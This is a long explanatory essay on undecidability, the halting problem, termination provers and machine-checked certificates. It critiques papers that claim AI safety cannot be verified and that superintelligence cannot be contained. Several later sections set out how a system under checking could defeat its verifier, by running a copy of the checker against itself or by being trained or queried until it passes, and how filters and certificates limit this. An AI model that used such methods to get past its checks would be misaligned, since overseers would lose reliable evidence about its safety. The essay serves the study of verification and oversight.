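# Machines that solve instances of undecidable problems, and what they show about automating alignment research

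## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves open

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no single algorithm gives the right answer on every instance. The best-known example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever on a given input. An instance is one particular case, such as one program with one input. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable dates from the 1930s. Whether a mathematical statement follows from a set of axioms is also undecidable, as is nearly every question about what a program does when it runs.

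Yet engineers have software that answers such questions. A termination prover tries to prove that a program always halts, or that it can run forever. These tools have succeeded on Windows device drivers, the code that connects the operating system to a printer or a disk. Other tools search for proofs of mathematical statements, and AI systems have recently found proofs that mathematicians had sought for more than a century. The theorems and the tools are compatible, and the reason bears on how far people can rely on machines to check that an AI system is safe.

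### The proof that no program decides halting

The usual proof starts by assuming that a perfect halting decider exists and then builds a program that defeats it. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give it in essentially these steps:

1. Suppose that a program H takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
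2. Build a new program q around H. Programs are text, so one program can serve as the input to another. When q receives a program p, it runs H to find out whether p halts on p's own text.
3. If H outputs "halts", q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", q stops at once.
4. Now run q on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, q loops. If H outputs "runs forever", q stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

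Logicians call this a diagonal argument because it can be pictured as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell shows whether the row's program halts on the column's text. By construction, q behaves differently from the first program in the first column, from the second program in the second column, and so on down the diagonal. It therefore matches no row, even though the table has a row for every program.

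People usually credit Alan Turing with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, but his 1936 paper doesn't discuss whether machines halt. Its machines are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, and they are meant to print digits forever. Turing called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits, and he used a diagonal argument to show that no procedure can identify all the circle-free machines. Suppose one could. We could then list those machines and compute a new sequence of 0s and 1s by flipping the nth digit of the nth machine's output. The machine that computes this sequence is itself circle-free, so it must be in the list, say at place n. But its nth digit would then have to differ from itself, so no such procedure exists.

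Turing derived from this that no procedure can determine whether a machine will ever print a 0. The undecidability of halting follows easily if the machine is made to stop when it prints the 0. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that Turing "essentially proved" the theorem. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, considers the attribution incorrect, noting that Stephen Kleene stated the problem in a 1952 book and Martin Davis named it in print in 1958.

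The proof also shows how a real tool fails. Suppose a tool T always finishes and never gives a wrong definite answer, but may output "unknown". We can build q around T as before, and have q stop if T outputs "unknown". On q's own text, T cannot output "halts" or "runs forever" without being wrong, so it outputs "unknown", and q stops. Anyone can confirm this by running q, and T's builders could then add q to the tool as a special case. But the improved tool would have a q of its own. Every such tool therefore fails on some program, however many special cases its builders add, but the theorem does not establish how often people will give a tool a program it cannot decide.

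### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to program behaviour in general. He showed that if a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it returns the square of its input. Suppose a perfect checker for this property existed. For any program a and input i, we could write a program t that takes a number n, runs a on i, and then returns n × n. This program returns the square of its input if a halts on i, and otherwise runs forever. Applying the checker to the text of t, without running t, would therefore determine whether a halts on i, which no algorithm can do for every a and i.

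The same reduction works if squaring is replaced with sorting a list or calculating a payroll, and some authors have applied it to the property "is a safe AI system". It does not work for properties of a program's text. Whether a program contains a loop instruction is decidable, and so is whether it obeys the rules of a strict programming language. Those rules can ensure that every program that obeys them behaves well in some respect.

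### Single instances and general methods

Lucas quotes the programmers' folklore that nobody can write a program that inspects other programs and determines "in every case" whether they will stop. People tend to remember the claim without the words "in every case".

Consider a single program with a single input. Write one program that prints "halts" whatever its input, and another that prints "runs forever". One of them is right about this case. An algorithm for any single instance therefore exists trivially, and so does one for any finite list of instances, since a table with the correct entries is an algorithm too. This is no help to somebody who does not know which table is correct. But it does locate the difficulty: undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions, and what is missing is one method that works for the whole family. How hard any particular member is remains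 a separate matter. Here are two members:

    while x > 0:  x := x − 1

    while x > 1:  if x is even then x := x / 2 else x := 3x + 1

Let x start as any positive whole number. The first loop always ends because x falls by one on each pass and the loop stops at zero. This one-line proof, in which x is called a ranking function, covers infinitely many starting values. In the second loop, x goes up as well as down. Starting from 7, it goes through 22, 11, 34 and 17 to a peak of 52, and reaches 1 at the sixteenth step.

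The Collatz conjecture is that the second loop ends for every starting number. ProofAtlas, a website for machine-checked mathematics, lists the full conjecture as open. Alongside it, the site lists a September 2026 manuscript that shows that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps.

Computers can check the Collatz conjecture for individual starting values, even very large ones. *Numerical verification of the Collatz conjecture for billion digit random numbers* (Elsenhans, 2025) gives an algorithm with which an ordinary PC can check a single number of up to ten billion digits. *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture* (Angeltveit, 2026) cites a computation by Barina that confirmed every starting value below 2⁷¹, and describes a method that should reach 2⁷⁷ with similar resources. These checks don't prove the conjecture for all numbers. Angeltveit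 thought such a proof was beyond current techniques, though that was in February 2026, before most of the year's AI proofs.

Failure to halt is also easier to recognise in some programs than in others. As Hamkins and Nenu point out, a program that returns to exactly the state it was in before will repeat itself forever, and another program watching it can detect this when it happens. Programs that run forever without repeating a state are the hard case. One example is a program that searches for ever larger pairs of primes that differ by two. If only finitely many such pairs exist, the program will eventually find the last one, then keep searching larger and larger numbers without ever returning to an earlier state.

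A physical computer has finite memory, so a program on it must either halt or repeat a state, and halting is strictly decidable. But a memory of one million bits has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so waiting for a repeat is hopeless. With unlimited memory, halting is undecidable in general, yet a one-sentence proof settles it for the countdown loop. Whether a problem is decidable is therefore a poor guide to how hard its instances are in practice.

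### Problems that are half solvable

For many undecidable problems, an algorithm can still confirm one of the two answers whenever it is correct. The classic case is provability in first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematics, which builds statements from "and", "not", "for every" and "there exists". In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an algorithm that determines whether any given formula of this logic is valid, or equivalently, whether it has a proof. Alonzo Church and Turing showed independently in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. Hamkins and Nenu give a modern form of Turing's argument. If a machine ever prints a 0, ordinary axioms of arithmetic prove that it does, because the run up to that point is finite and can be written out. If it never prints a 0, the axioms do not prove that it does. An algorithm for provability would therefore determine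 whether any given machine ever prints a 0.

Still, anyone can confirm a "yes" by brute-force search. The search goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and tests whether each is a correct proof of the statement by checking that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. It will find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever, and the person waiting never learns that there is no proof. Problems like this are semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Whether a program halts on a given input is also semi-decidable, since one can run the program and see it halt if it does.

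Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, is also undecidable. It asks for a method to tell whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. No algorithm can do this for every equation, because mathematicians have shown how to encode the run of any Turing machine as an equation of this kind. Some equations can still be settled. Trying all combinations of integers will find a solution if there is one, but for x² − 4y − 2 = 0 that search would never end. We can prove that this equation has no integer solution, because x² would have to leave remainder 2 on division by 4, and square numbers leave only 0 or 1.

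If the "no" answers to a semi-decidable problem were also semi-decidable, the problem would be decidable, since one could alternate between the two searches until one of them stopped. The halting problem is undecidable, so every reliable method of confirming that programs run forever must miss some programs that do. Adding more proof techniques shrinks the set of missed programs but never empties it, and for some machines even the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle whether they halt. Termination provers usually tackle a harder question, whether a program halts on every input. Running the program can't confirm this, because there are infinitely many inputs to try. Turing's circle-free question has the same form ("for every n, the machine at some point prints its nth digit"), and Hamkins and Nenu explain that it is strictly harder than the halting problem.

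### What a tool can give up

A tool is sound if it never gives a wrong definite answer, though it may often answer "unknown". It is complete if it gives a definite answer on every instance. No tool can be both for an undecidable problem, so its builders must choose what to give up.

A program can give up soundness and guess whether code will hang. If it is usually right, it may be good enough for deciding which code a human should look at first. It is a bad basis for a guarantee, because its errors look the same as its correct answers.

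Another way to deal with undecidability is to restrict the input. Some programming languages allow only loops and recursions whose termination is evident from the code, so every program in those languages terminates. But programmers have to rewrite harmless code that the rules exclude.

Most of the tools that matter for verification keep soundness and give up completeness. A typical termination prover, for example, is weak at multiplication. After an instruction that sets x to y × z, it may treat x as if it could have any value. A loop that ends for every value of x also ends for the actual one, so a proof that covers every value is valid. But some loops end only because of the actual value of y × z, and for those the tool returns "unknown", as it does when it runs out of time.

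Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that returns "unknown" every time never errs. A tool's usefulness depends on how often it returns a definite answer on the programs people care about, which only measurement can show. In 2011 Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko, who had helped to develop termination provers, complained that many colleagues never got as far as measuring. Those colleagues had wrongly concluded that because termination can't always be proved, it can never be proved. Discussions that could have led to useful partial solutions had ended when someone remarked that a problem was "like the halting problem".

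The logician Moshe Vardi took up their argument the same year and went further, calling for computer scientists to rethink what unsolvability means. He considered software development a branch of engineering, in which analysis provides confidence rather than a mathematical guarantee. He argued that the tools succeed because programmers almost never have deep reasons in mind for why their loops end. Most real programs that terminate therefore do so for simple reasons, and a tool that looks for simple reasons will usually find them.

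That explanation seems right, but it also means that the success rate depends on who writes the programs. A prover that does well on drivers written by Microsoft engineers might do much worse on code designed to defeat it, or on code from an AI system that does not share human programmers' habits. The theory does not determine the success rate for a new source of programs.

### Certificates

Vardi's confidence is justified only if there is good reason to believe the tool is sound, and provers are large programs with bugs of their own. A certificate, which software verification competitions call a witness, reduces how much anyone has to trust the tool. It is evidence that the tool outputs along with its answer and that a separate, simpler program can check. For an equation, the certificate is a solution. For a program that halts on one input, it can be the number of steps the run takes. For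 the countdown loop, it is the quantity x, together with the facts that x falls at every step and cannot fall below zero. Checking these certificates is routine, even when finding them takes ingenuity or an enormous search.

The user then does not need to trust the searcher. It may be full of bugs, a neural network that nobody understands, or the work of an adversary. If its certificate is bad, the check fails and the user loses some computing time.

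The division of labour between suggesting the steps of a proof and checking them is old. In *A mechanical proof of the unsolvability of the halting problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) had a program check a proof of the theorem that limits such programs. They suggested definitions and intermediate lemmas, and the program verified them. Since then, the scale has grown and who does the suggesting has changed. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes how Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The formal proof is an archive of 17 million lines in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing and mechanically checking proofs). A reliable checker removes the need for a person to read the proof line by line, which would be impossible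 at that length.

We still have to trust the checker and the computer it runs on, the axioms, and the statement that the certificate proves. Trusting the checker is harder when the searcher is powerful, because a determined search might find a flaw that ordinary users would never stumble on. The statement is the most awkward of the three, because it can be about a different machine from the one that runs the program. Take a loop that starts with x = 10 and subtracts 2³² for as long as x is greater than 9. Over the ordinary integers it ends after one step, and a certificate for that claim would be correct. But on a computer that stores x as an unsigned 32-bit number, subtracting 2³² leaves x at 10, so the loop runs forever.

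AI-generated mathematics faces the same risk. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

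### Two inferences about alignment research

Automated alignment research means using AI systems to research how to make AI systems safe and faithful to human intentions. It could include running experiments on models, reviewing code, and making or checking arguments that a system is safe to deploy. The record of machines on undecidable problems suggests two conclusions about such research, one much bolder than the other.

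Undecidability does not rule out machine checking of safety claims. It is a theorem that no algorithm can verify every possible AI system, but treating this as an objection to all machine checking infers too much from it, a mistake Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko described. Developers need verdicts only on the systems they plan to deploy. They can choose designs that are easier to verify, and they can decline to deploy a system when the checker returns "unknown". Whether this is useful in practice depends on whether people can write the safety claims they care about as formal statements, and on whether the checker returns "unknown" for nearly every system of interest.

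The strong conclusion is that success on undecidable problems is evidence that machines can be trusted with alignment research, and recent mathematics makes this conclusion somewhat appealing. Provability is undecidable, yet djbinder (2026) judges in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the leading AI systems have become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems, with dozens solved in a few months by AI systems or by people who relied heavily on them. If machines can do that, it might seem natural to assign them alignment research next.

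Solving instances of undecidable problems does not establish that AI systems can automate alignment research, for two reasons. First, when a system's proof comes with a certificate, nobody has to trust the system. The success shows skill at searching, but it doesn't show how the system would behave on work that no checker can grade, and much of alignment research may be work of that kind. Second, "undecidable" describes a whole family of questions and not the difficulty of the ones solved, so even a proof that a countdown loop ends counts as a success on an undecidable problem.

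## Theorems that no algorithm can verify AI safety, and the replies

Since 2016, several papers have applied the halting proof to AI safety. Most of their theorems are correct, and most are short applications of results from the 1930s and 1950s. The papers' conclusions are often much stronger than their theorems. The undecidability proofs assume that a checker must handle arbitrary programs, that those programs have unlimited memory and can take inputs of any length, and that the checker must always give the exact answer and never "unknown". Developers can drop any of these assumptions, but dropping each one has drawbacks.

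### The harming problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known theorem, which states that the harming problem is undecidable. A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human, and the harming problem is to decide whether a program R, run on data D, will harm humans. The proof is the previous section's reduction for squaring, with harm in place of n × n. For any program T and input I, one can write a program HaltHarm that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then runs a routine that certainly harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a perfect checker for harm would solve the halting problem.

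Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. The machine could then run HaltHarm with any T and I. They conclude that total containment is impossible, because no algorithm can block such a machine in exactly the cases where it would do harm.

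But a developer could reject this machine without solving the halting problem, because it harms people when given HaltHarm with a T that halts at once. The theorem rules out an algorithm that perfectly sorts the machine's inputs into harmful and harmless ones. Whether the machine is safe on all its inputs is a separate question, and this example shows that it is not.

IMDEA Networks, a co-author's institute, claimed more than the theorem proves. Its article *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* reported that the team had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI would not be possible. The 2021 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is more careful. In a passage missing from the 2016 preprint, it compares containment to checking source code, where people accept approximate solutions, and concludes that the best case is a small but positive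 error rate. Even this doesn't follow, because a checker that may output "unknown" can have an error rate of zero if its users accept that it will leave some safe machines uncertified.

### Particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within two months. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that engineers verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The response also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program, since its builders could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for the calculations they do.

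Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs, while a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. Without that generality, they say, it couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This argument is about usefulness and isn't part of the theorem. The point about languages is also weak, since a countdown loop written in a general-purpose language is still easy to verify.

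In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) similarly infer from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. This does not follow, because an undecidable family of programs can have predictable members, such as CSER's example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

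The Cambridge reply is weaker for AI agents that write and run new programs. Checking such an agent in advance means predicting the effects of code that does not exist yet. The agent writes that code for a purpose, so it is not arbitrary, but nobody has chosen it to be easy to verify. Developers could forbid the agent to run its own code, but that would make it much less useful. They could instead let it run code only under strict limits or with a certificate. CSER did not claim that any of this would be easy, and warned that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when they are predictable in principle.

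### Systems designed to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start from a similar theorem but draw a far more hopeful conclusion. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that takes a model's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The problem is to decide whether the judge would return "true" for a given model on every input.

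No verifier can correctly decide whether every model is aligned, by the same diagonal argument used for the halting problem. A model could contain a copy of the verifier, run it on the model's own code, and then behave contrary to the verdict. The argument assumes that the verifier always outputs either "aligned" or "misaligned" and that the model has enough time and memory to finish running the verifier.

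Melo and colleagues propose avoiding arbitrary models. Engineers would start from components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. They could build infinitely many systems this way, all guaranteed to have the property. For example, a feedforward neural network, in which data passes once through a fixed series of layers, always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations.

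If the input has a fixed length of L bits, one could in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output. For 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, that means roughly 10³⁰¹ runs. A filter takes far less computation. The judge checks each output as the system produces it, and the system replaces any rejected output with a stock one that the judge accepts, so nobody has to predict what the model will do. The classifiers that AI companies train to block harmful outputs work in much the same way, but without a guarantee, because they learn from examples. Even a guaranteed filter is only as good as its judge, and Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge as the main practical difficulty.

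They also maintain that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable. This holds only if its inputs are limited too, as they are for a feedforward network. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program T for n steps, and output something harmful if T has halted by then. It halts on every input, but it is safe on every input only if T never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every T. A cap on the total running time is enough, because a program can read only a limited amount of input before its time runs out.

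A language model generates text piece by piece until it produces a stop marker, which it might never do, so developers cap the length. But an agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop that may have no cap, and a judge that examines one output at a time may approve every step of a harmful sequence. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that forces the agent to stop. They also suggest giving the agent a goal in which a growing time penalty eventually outweighs any reward. The counter works whatever the agent's goals are, but the penalty works only if the agent pursues the goal its designers specified, which is what the verifier was supposed to establish.

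Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting systems to finite machines does not remove undecidability. An algorithm can check whether a logical statement holds in one finite configuration, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement holds in all of them. This matters if the safety guarantee has to cover every possible machine, but a developer who knows the hardware needs a guarantee only for that machine.

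### The cost of checking a finite network

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once and calculate with numbers of limited precision. She argues instead that verifying them would take too much computation. Her main evidence is a 2017 theorem by Guy Katz and colleagues, which shows that finding an input on which a feedforward network violates a simple numerical requirement is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed input by running the network on it. But a method that quickly found violations in every network that has them would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

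The reason is that networks can encode logic puzzles. In the standard puzzle, we get a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and must choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. The networks in question consist of units that compute a weighted sum s of their inputs and output max(0, s), so a negative sum becomes zero. To turn the puzzle into a network, give it one input between 0 and 1 for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and have it compute the following:

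- For each clause, a score. For "a or b or not c" the score is 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. It never exceeds 1.
- For each letter, a penalty of a − max(0, 2a − 1). This is zero if a is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between.
- As its output, the sum of the scores minus the sum of the penalties.

If there are m clauses, the output can reach m only if the puzzle has a solution. Proving that the output always stays below m is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

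The problem is hard because each unit can be on (positive) or off (zero). If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods settle the question fast. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Exact solvers try to rule out most combinations without examining them, but in the worst case they can't. Faster tools calculate a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. These tools are sound, but they are incomplete because they ignore how the units are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, they may put x − x anywhere between −1 and 1.

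Agarwal tested such a tool on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network had to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. The tool certified parts of the square covering up to 49% of its area, but was inconclusive for parts covering 64% or more. She presents this as confirming her impossibility result. But the 32 units define 32 lines, which divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear in each. A computer could check all the regions exactly in moments, so the failure comes from the choice of tool.

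With many layers and thousands of inputs, the number of regions grows rapidly, and verification takes a lot of computation. NP-completeness is about the worst cases, so how much computation a given network requires remains open. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues from a related hardness claim that verifying a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. This is possible, but a worst-case theorem doesn't show that verifying any particular AI would take that long.

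### Checkers that can only run tests

Under Agarwal's other theorem, the "statistical barrier", any checker that is sound and fast must be incomplete. She illustrates it with a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. The classifier counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. A checker whose tests all miss that interval gets identical results from both, so if it is sound, it can certify neither. More tests narrow the untested gaps, but with n tests, at least one gap is always at least 1/(n + 1) wide.

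Agarwal describes this barrier as independent of computing power, which is correct for a checker that can only run the system and look at its outputs. But a checker that can read the threshold in the classifier's code can compare it with 0.05 without running any tests. Although her definition gives the checker the whole system as input, her proof lets it use only test results, so she has proved a limit on testing. Her broader conclusion, that no checker can be sound, complete and fast at once, still follows from the NP-completeness result if no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

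The limit on testing matters in practice because most evidence about AI safety comes from tests. Agarwal cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. That figure comes from one set of prompts and doesn't guarantee anything about how the model behaves on others.

Gumbau Mezquita proves a similar result using a system that behaves well on the finite set of inputs the checker examines and badly on all others. He claims that any checker that finishes can examine only finitely many inputs, but the one-line proof for the countdown loop is a counterexample. His claim is closer to the truth for large neural networks, because people can read every parameter of such a network and still not know what it will do.

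### Systems that modify themselves

A safety certificate for one version of a system may not hold after the system modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as an update rule, a program that takes the text of one version of a system and outputs the text of the next. He shows that for certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update leaves that program's safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having the same safety status before and after the update.

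From this he infers the much stronger claim that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a program will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. He concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

This doesn't follow, and his own example refutes it. In the example, a program is "safe" if it halts on every input, and the update produces a version that runs forever on every input except 0. Every update of a safe program is therefore unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question is whether the current program is safe.

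One can prove the weaker claim that, for some update rules, no general method can predict whether a safe program will stay safe. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and each new version first runs the old version on input 1 and then outputs 0. The new version is safe only if the old one halts on input 1, and no general method can determine this, even given that the old version is safe.

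Other rules preserve the guarantee. One is to pass every version's outputs through a filter that the system cannot alter, so that changes behind the filter do not affect the guarantee. Another is to require each new version to come with a proof of its safety, which a simple checker examines before the version runs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses measures of both kinds and accepts that restricting the permitted changes can put a system outside his theorem. He regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, which is fair, since the system would have to forgo safe improvements that nobody can prove safe.

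He also argues that using one AI system to supervise another only moves the problem, because an adequate supervisor would be just as general and as hard to verify. This objection is serious if people must simply trust the supervisor, but weaker if the supervisor has to output certificates that a simple program can check.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

The previous section's argument that every sound tool must output "unknown" on some program reappears in Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2025). They call a system accurate if it is sound, trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

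Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs halt on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G, which takes as input a program P and a purported record of a run of A. G checks whether the record is a genuine run in which A concludes that P always halts. If not, G stops. If so, G runs P on the same pair of inputs and then outputs something different from P's output. If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when P always halts. But an accurate A can never conclude this about G. If it did, running G on its own code and the record of that conclusion would produce an output that differs from itself, which is impossible. People who trust A to be accurate can therefore prove that G always halts, but A must abstain.

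The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that humans reason better than machines. The human proof assumes that A is accurate, and it establishes nothing if A isn't. A could also prove that G always halts if A is accurate, and a second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could reach the same conclusion as the humans. The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since one contrived failure violates it. Panigrahy and Sharan note that their results concern the worst case and that such a system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

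Their extensions bear more directly on safety. One covers programs that enter states designated as harmful, provided that A itself always halts and never enters such a state. Another allows A to answer with probabilities that are off by as much as 0.25. There is still a program on which A must always abstain, even though the program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

### Systems that adapt to their checker

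The programs that defeat a checker in these self-referential proofs contain the checker itself. Finite machines limit this construction but do not prevent it. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for any time limit, there is a program that will not halt within the limit, and anyone who trusts the checker can prove this in a few lines. Yet the checker must output "unknown" unless it runs for almost as long as the limit. A checker with more time than the program it examines can avoid this problem, because the program runs out of time before it can finish running the checker. Developers can also keep the checker's code away from the system being checked.

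They lose part of this advantage if the system can query the checker many times, or if they train it until it passes. The system then doesn't need a copy of the checker, because repeated attempts select for whatever the checker misses. The theorems prove that some program defeats the checker, but they don't show whether training would produce one, or how soon.

The title of the 2026 paper *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* is a fair summary of what such theorems can prove. Every sound checker leaves some safe programs uncertified. The proofs use programs constructed for this purpose, so they don't show how many of the systems people want to deploy would also be safe but uncertified. Gumbau Mezquita, whose conclusions are among the most pessimistic, agrees that whether this ever happens to a particular system is an empirical question.

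## How termination provers work and what their competitions record

How often a sound checker returns "unknown" has to be measured, and developers of termination provers have measured it for their tools in an annual competition since 2004. The provers settle most of the programs in some collections and few in others. They also occasionally give wrong answers, although their developers intend them to be sound.

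### Solving for a ranking function

In the following loop, x and y are integers of any size, and the program may take either branch on each pass, perhaps because a user decides:

    while x > 0 and y > 0:
        either  x := x − 1 and y := y + 1      (branch A)
        or      y := y − 1                     (branch B)

Neither variable is a ranking function, because branch B leaves x alone and branch A raises y. A prover therefore looks for a combination. It assumes that the ranking function has the form f = ax + by + c, and collects the conditions that the unknown numbers a, b and c must meet:

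- Branch A changes f by b − a, so a − b must be at least 1.
- Branch B changes f by −b, so b must be at least 1.
- f must not be negative while the loop is running, which means whenever x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1.

The conditions on the branches are ordinary inequalities, but the condition that f is never negative covers infinitely many values of x and y. A lemma that Gyula Farkas published in 1902 lets us replace that condition with three inequalities. It implies that ax + by + c is non-negative for all x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 only if we can write it as p(x − 1) + q(y − 1) + r, where p, q and r are non-negative numbers. Matching the two expressions gives p = a, q = b and r = a + b + c, so the three inequalities are a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and a + b + c ≥ 0.

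An SMT solver, which searches for values that make a formula true, quickly finds a solution such as a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0. This gives the ranking function 2x + y, which also bounds the running time. If x starts at 3 and y at 5, the loop makes at most 11 passes.

If the conditions have no solution, the loop has no ranking function of this form, but it may still end for another reason.

### A loop that needs an ordered pair

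Suppose branch A sets y to an arbitrary value:

    while x > 0 and y > 0:
        either  x := x − 1 and y := any integer   (branch A)
        or      y := y − 1                        (branch B)

This loop always ends, but no ranking function with whole-number values can prove it. Suppose one existed, and let k be its value at x = 2 and y = 1. It falls by at least 1 on every pass and never goes below zero, so at most k passes remain. But branch A can set x to 1 and y to k, after which branch B can run k times. That makes k + 1 passes, which is a contradiction.

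The ordered pair (x, y) does work. We compare pairs in dictionary order, by x first and by y only if the x values are equal, so (2, 1) is larger than (1, 1000000). Branch A lowers the pair because it lowers x, and branch B lowers it because it leaves x unchanged and lowers y. The pair can't fall forever, because x can fall only a limited number of times before it reaches zero, and after its last fall the program can only take branch B, which counts y down.

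A prover can find the pair one component at a time. It looks for a quantity that no branch raises and at least one branch lowers. Here x qualifies, so an endless run could take branch A only finitely often. The prover deletes branch A and finds y as a ranking function for the rest of the loop. If it cannot delete every branch this way, it returns "unknown" or tries another method.

### Arguments made of several pieces

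In a large program with nested loops, finding the right order for the components is difficult. In 2004 Podelski and Rybalchenko introduced a method that needs no order. It uses a transition invariant, a statement that is true of any two moments in a run of the program. For the loop above, the invariant is that x or y has fallen from a positive value between any earlier pass and any later one.

Checking single passes isn't enough. Suppose branch A lowered x by 1 and raised y by 1, and branch B did the opposite. Every pass would lower one of the variables, yet the program could alternate between (5, 5) and (4, 6) forever. The transition invariant rules out this loop because after two passes neither variable is lower than when it started.

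The method is valid because the statement cannot be true of a program that runs forever. If it were, each pair of moments could be labelled "x" or "y", according to which variable had fallen between them. A theorem of Frank Ramsey implies that infinitely many of these moments can be chosen so that every pair of them has the same label. If that label is "x", for example, then x falls from each chosen moment to the next and is positive every time, which is impossible for an integer.

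Terminator, which Microsoft researchers built for device drivers, puts such a statement together by trial and error:

1. It starts with a candidate, such as "x has fallen".
2. It adds code to the program that saves the value of x at an arbitrary moment and compares it with x later. Another tool then searches for a run in which the comparison fails.
3. If the search finds one, such as a pass through branch B, Terminator looks for a ranking function for that path alone. It finds y, extends the candidate to "x has fallen or y has fallen", and returns to step 2.
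4. If the other tool proves that no run fails, the program terminates. If a failing path has no ranking function that Terminator can find, the answer is not a termination proof.

Step 2 is itself undecidable, so the search may run out of time. In 2011, provers could at best handle simple systems code of about 30,000 lines.

UAutomizer, from the University of Freiburg, also works path by path. It picks one apparently endless path through the program and proves that no run can follow it forever. Then it finds the other paths the same proof covers and removes them all. The program terminates if no endless path is left.

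### Dependency pairs

Many provers work on rewriting systems, which are sets of rules for replacing one expression with another. A run continues until no rule applies. The following system divides by repeated subtraction, with s(n) standing for n + 1:

    minus(x, 0)        →  x
    minus(s(x), s(y))  →  minus(x, y)
    quot(0, s(y))      →  0
    quot(s(x), s(y))   →  s(quot(minus(x, y), s(y)))

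The last rule makes the expression longer, so its length is no use as a ranking function. In the late 1990s Thomas Arts and Jürgen Giesl developed a way around this. An endless run needs an endless chain of function calls, so it is enough to look at the calls. Their method lists a dependency pair for each call on the right of a rule, here written in capitals:

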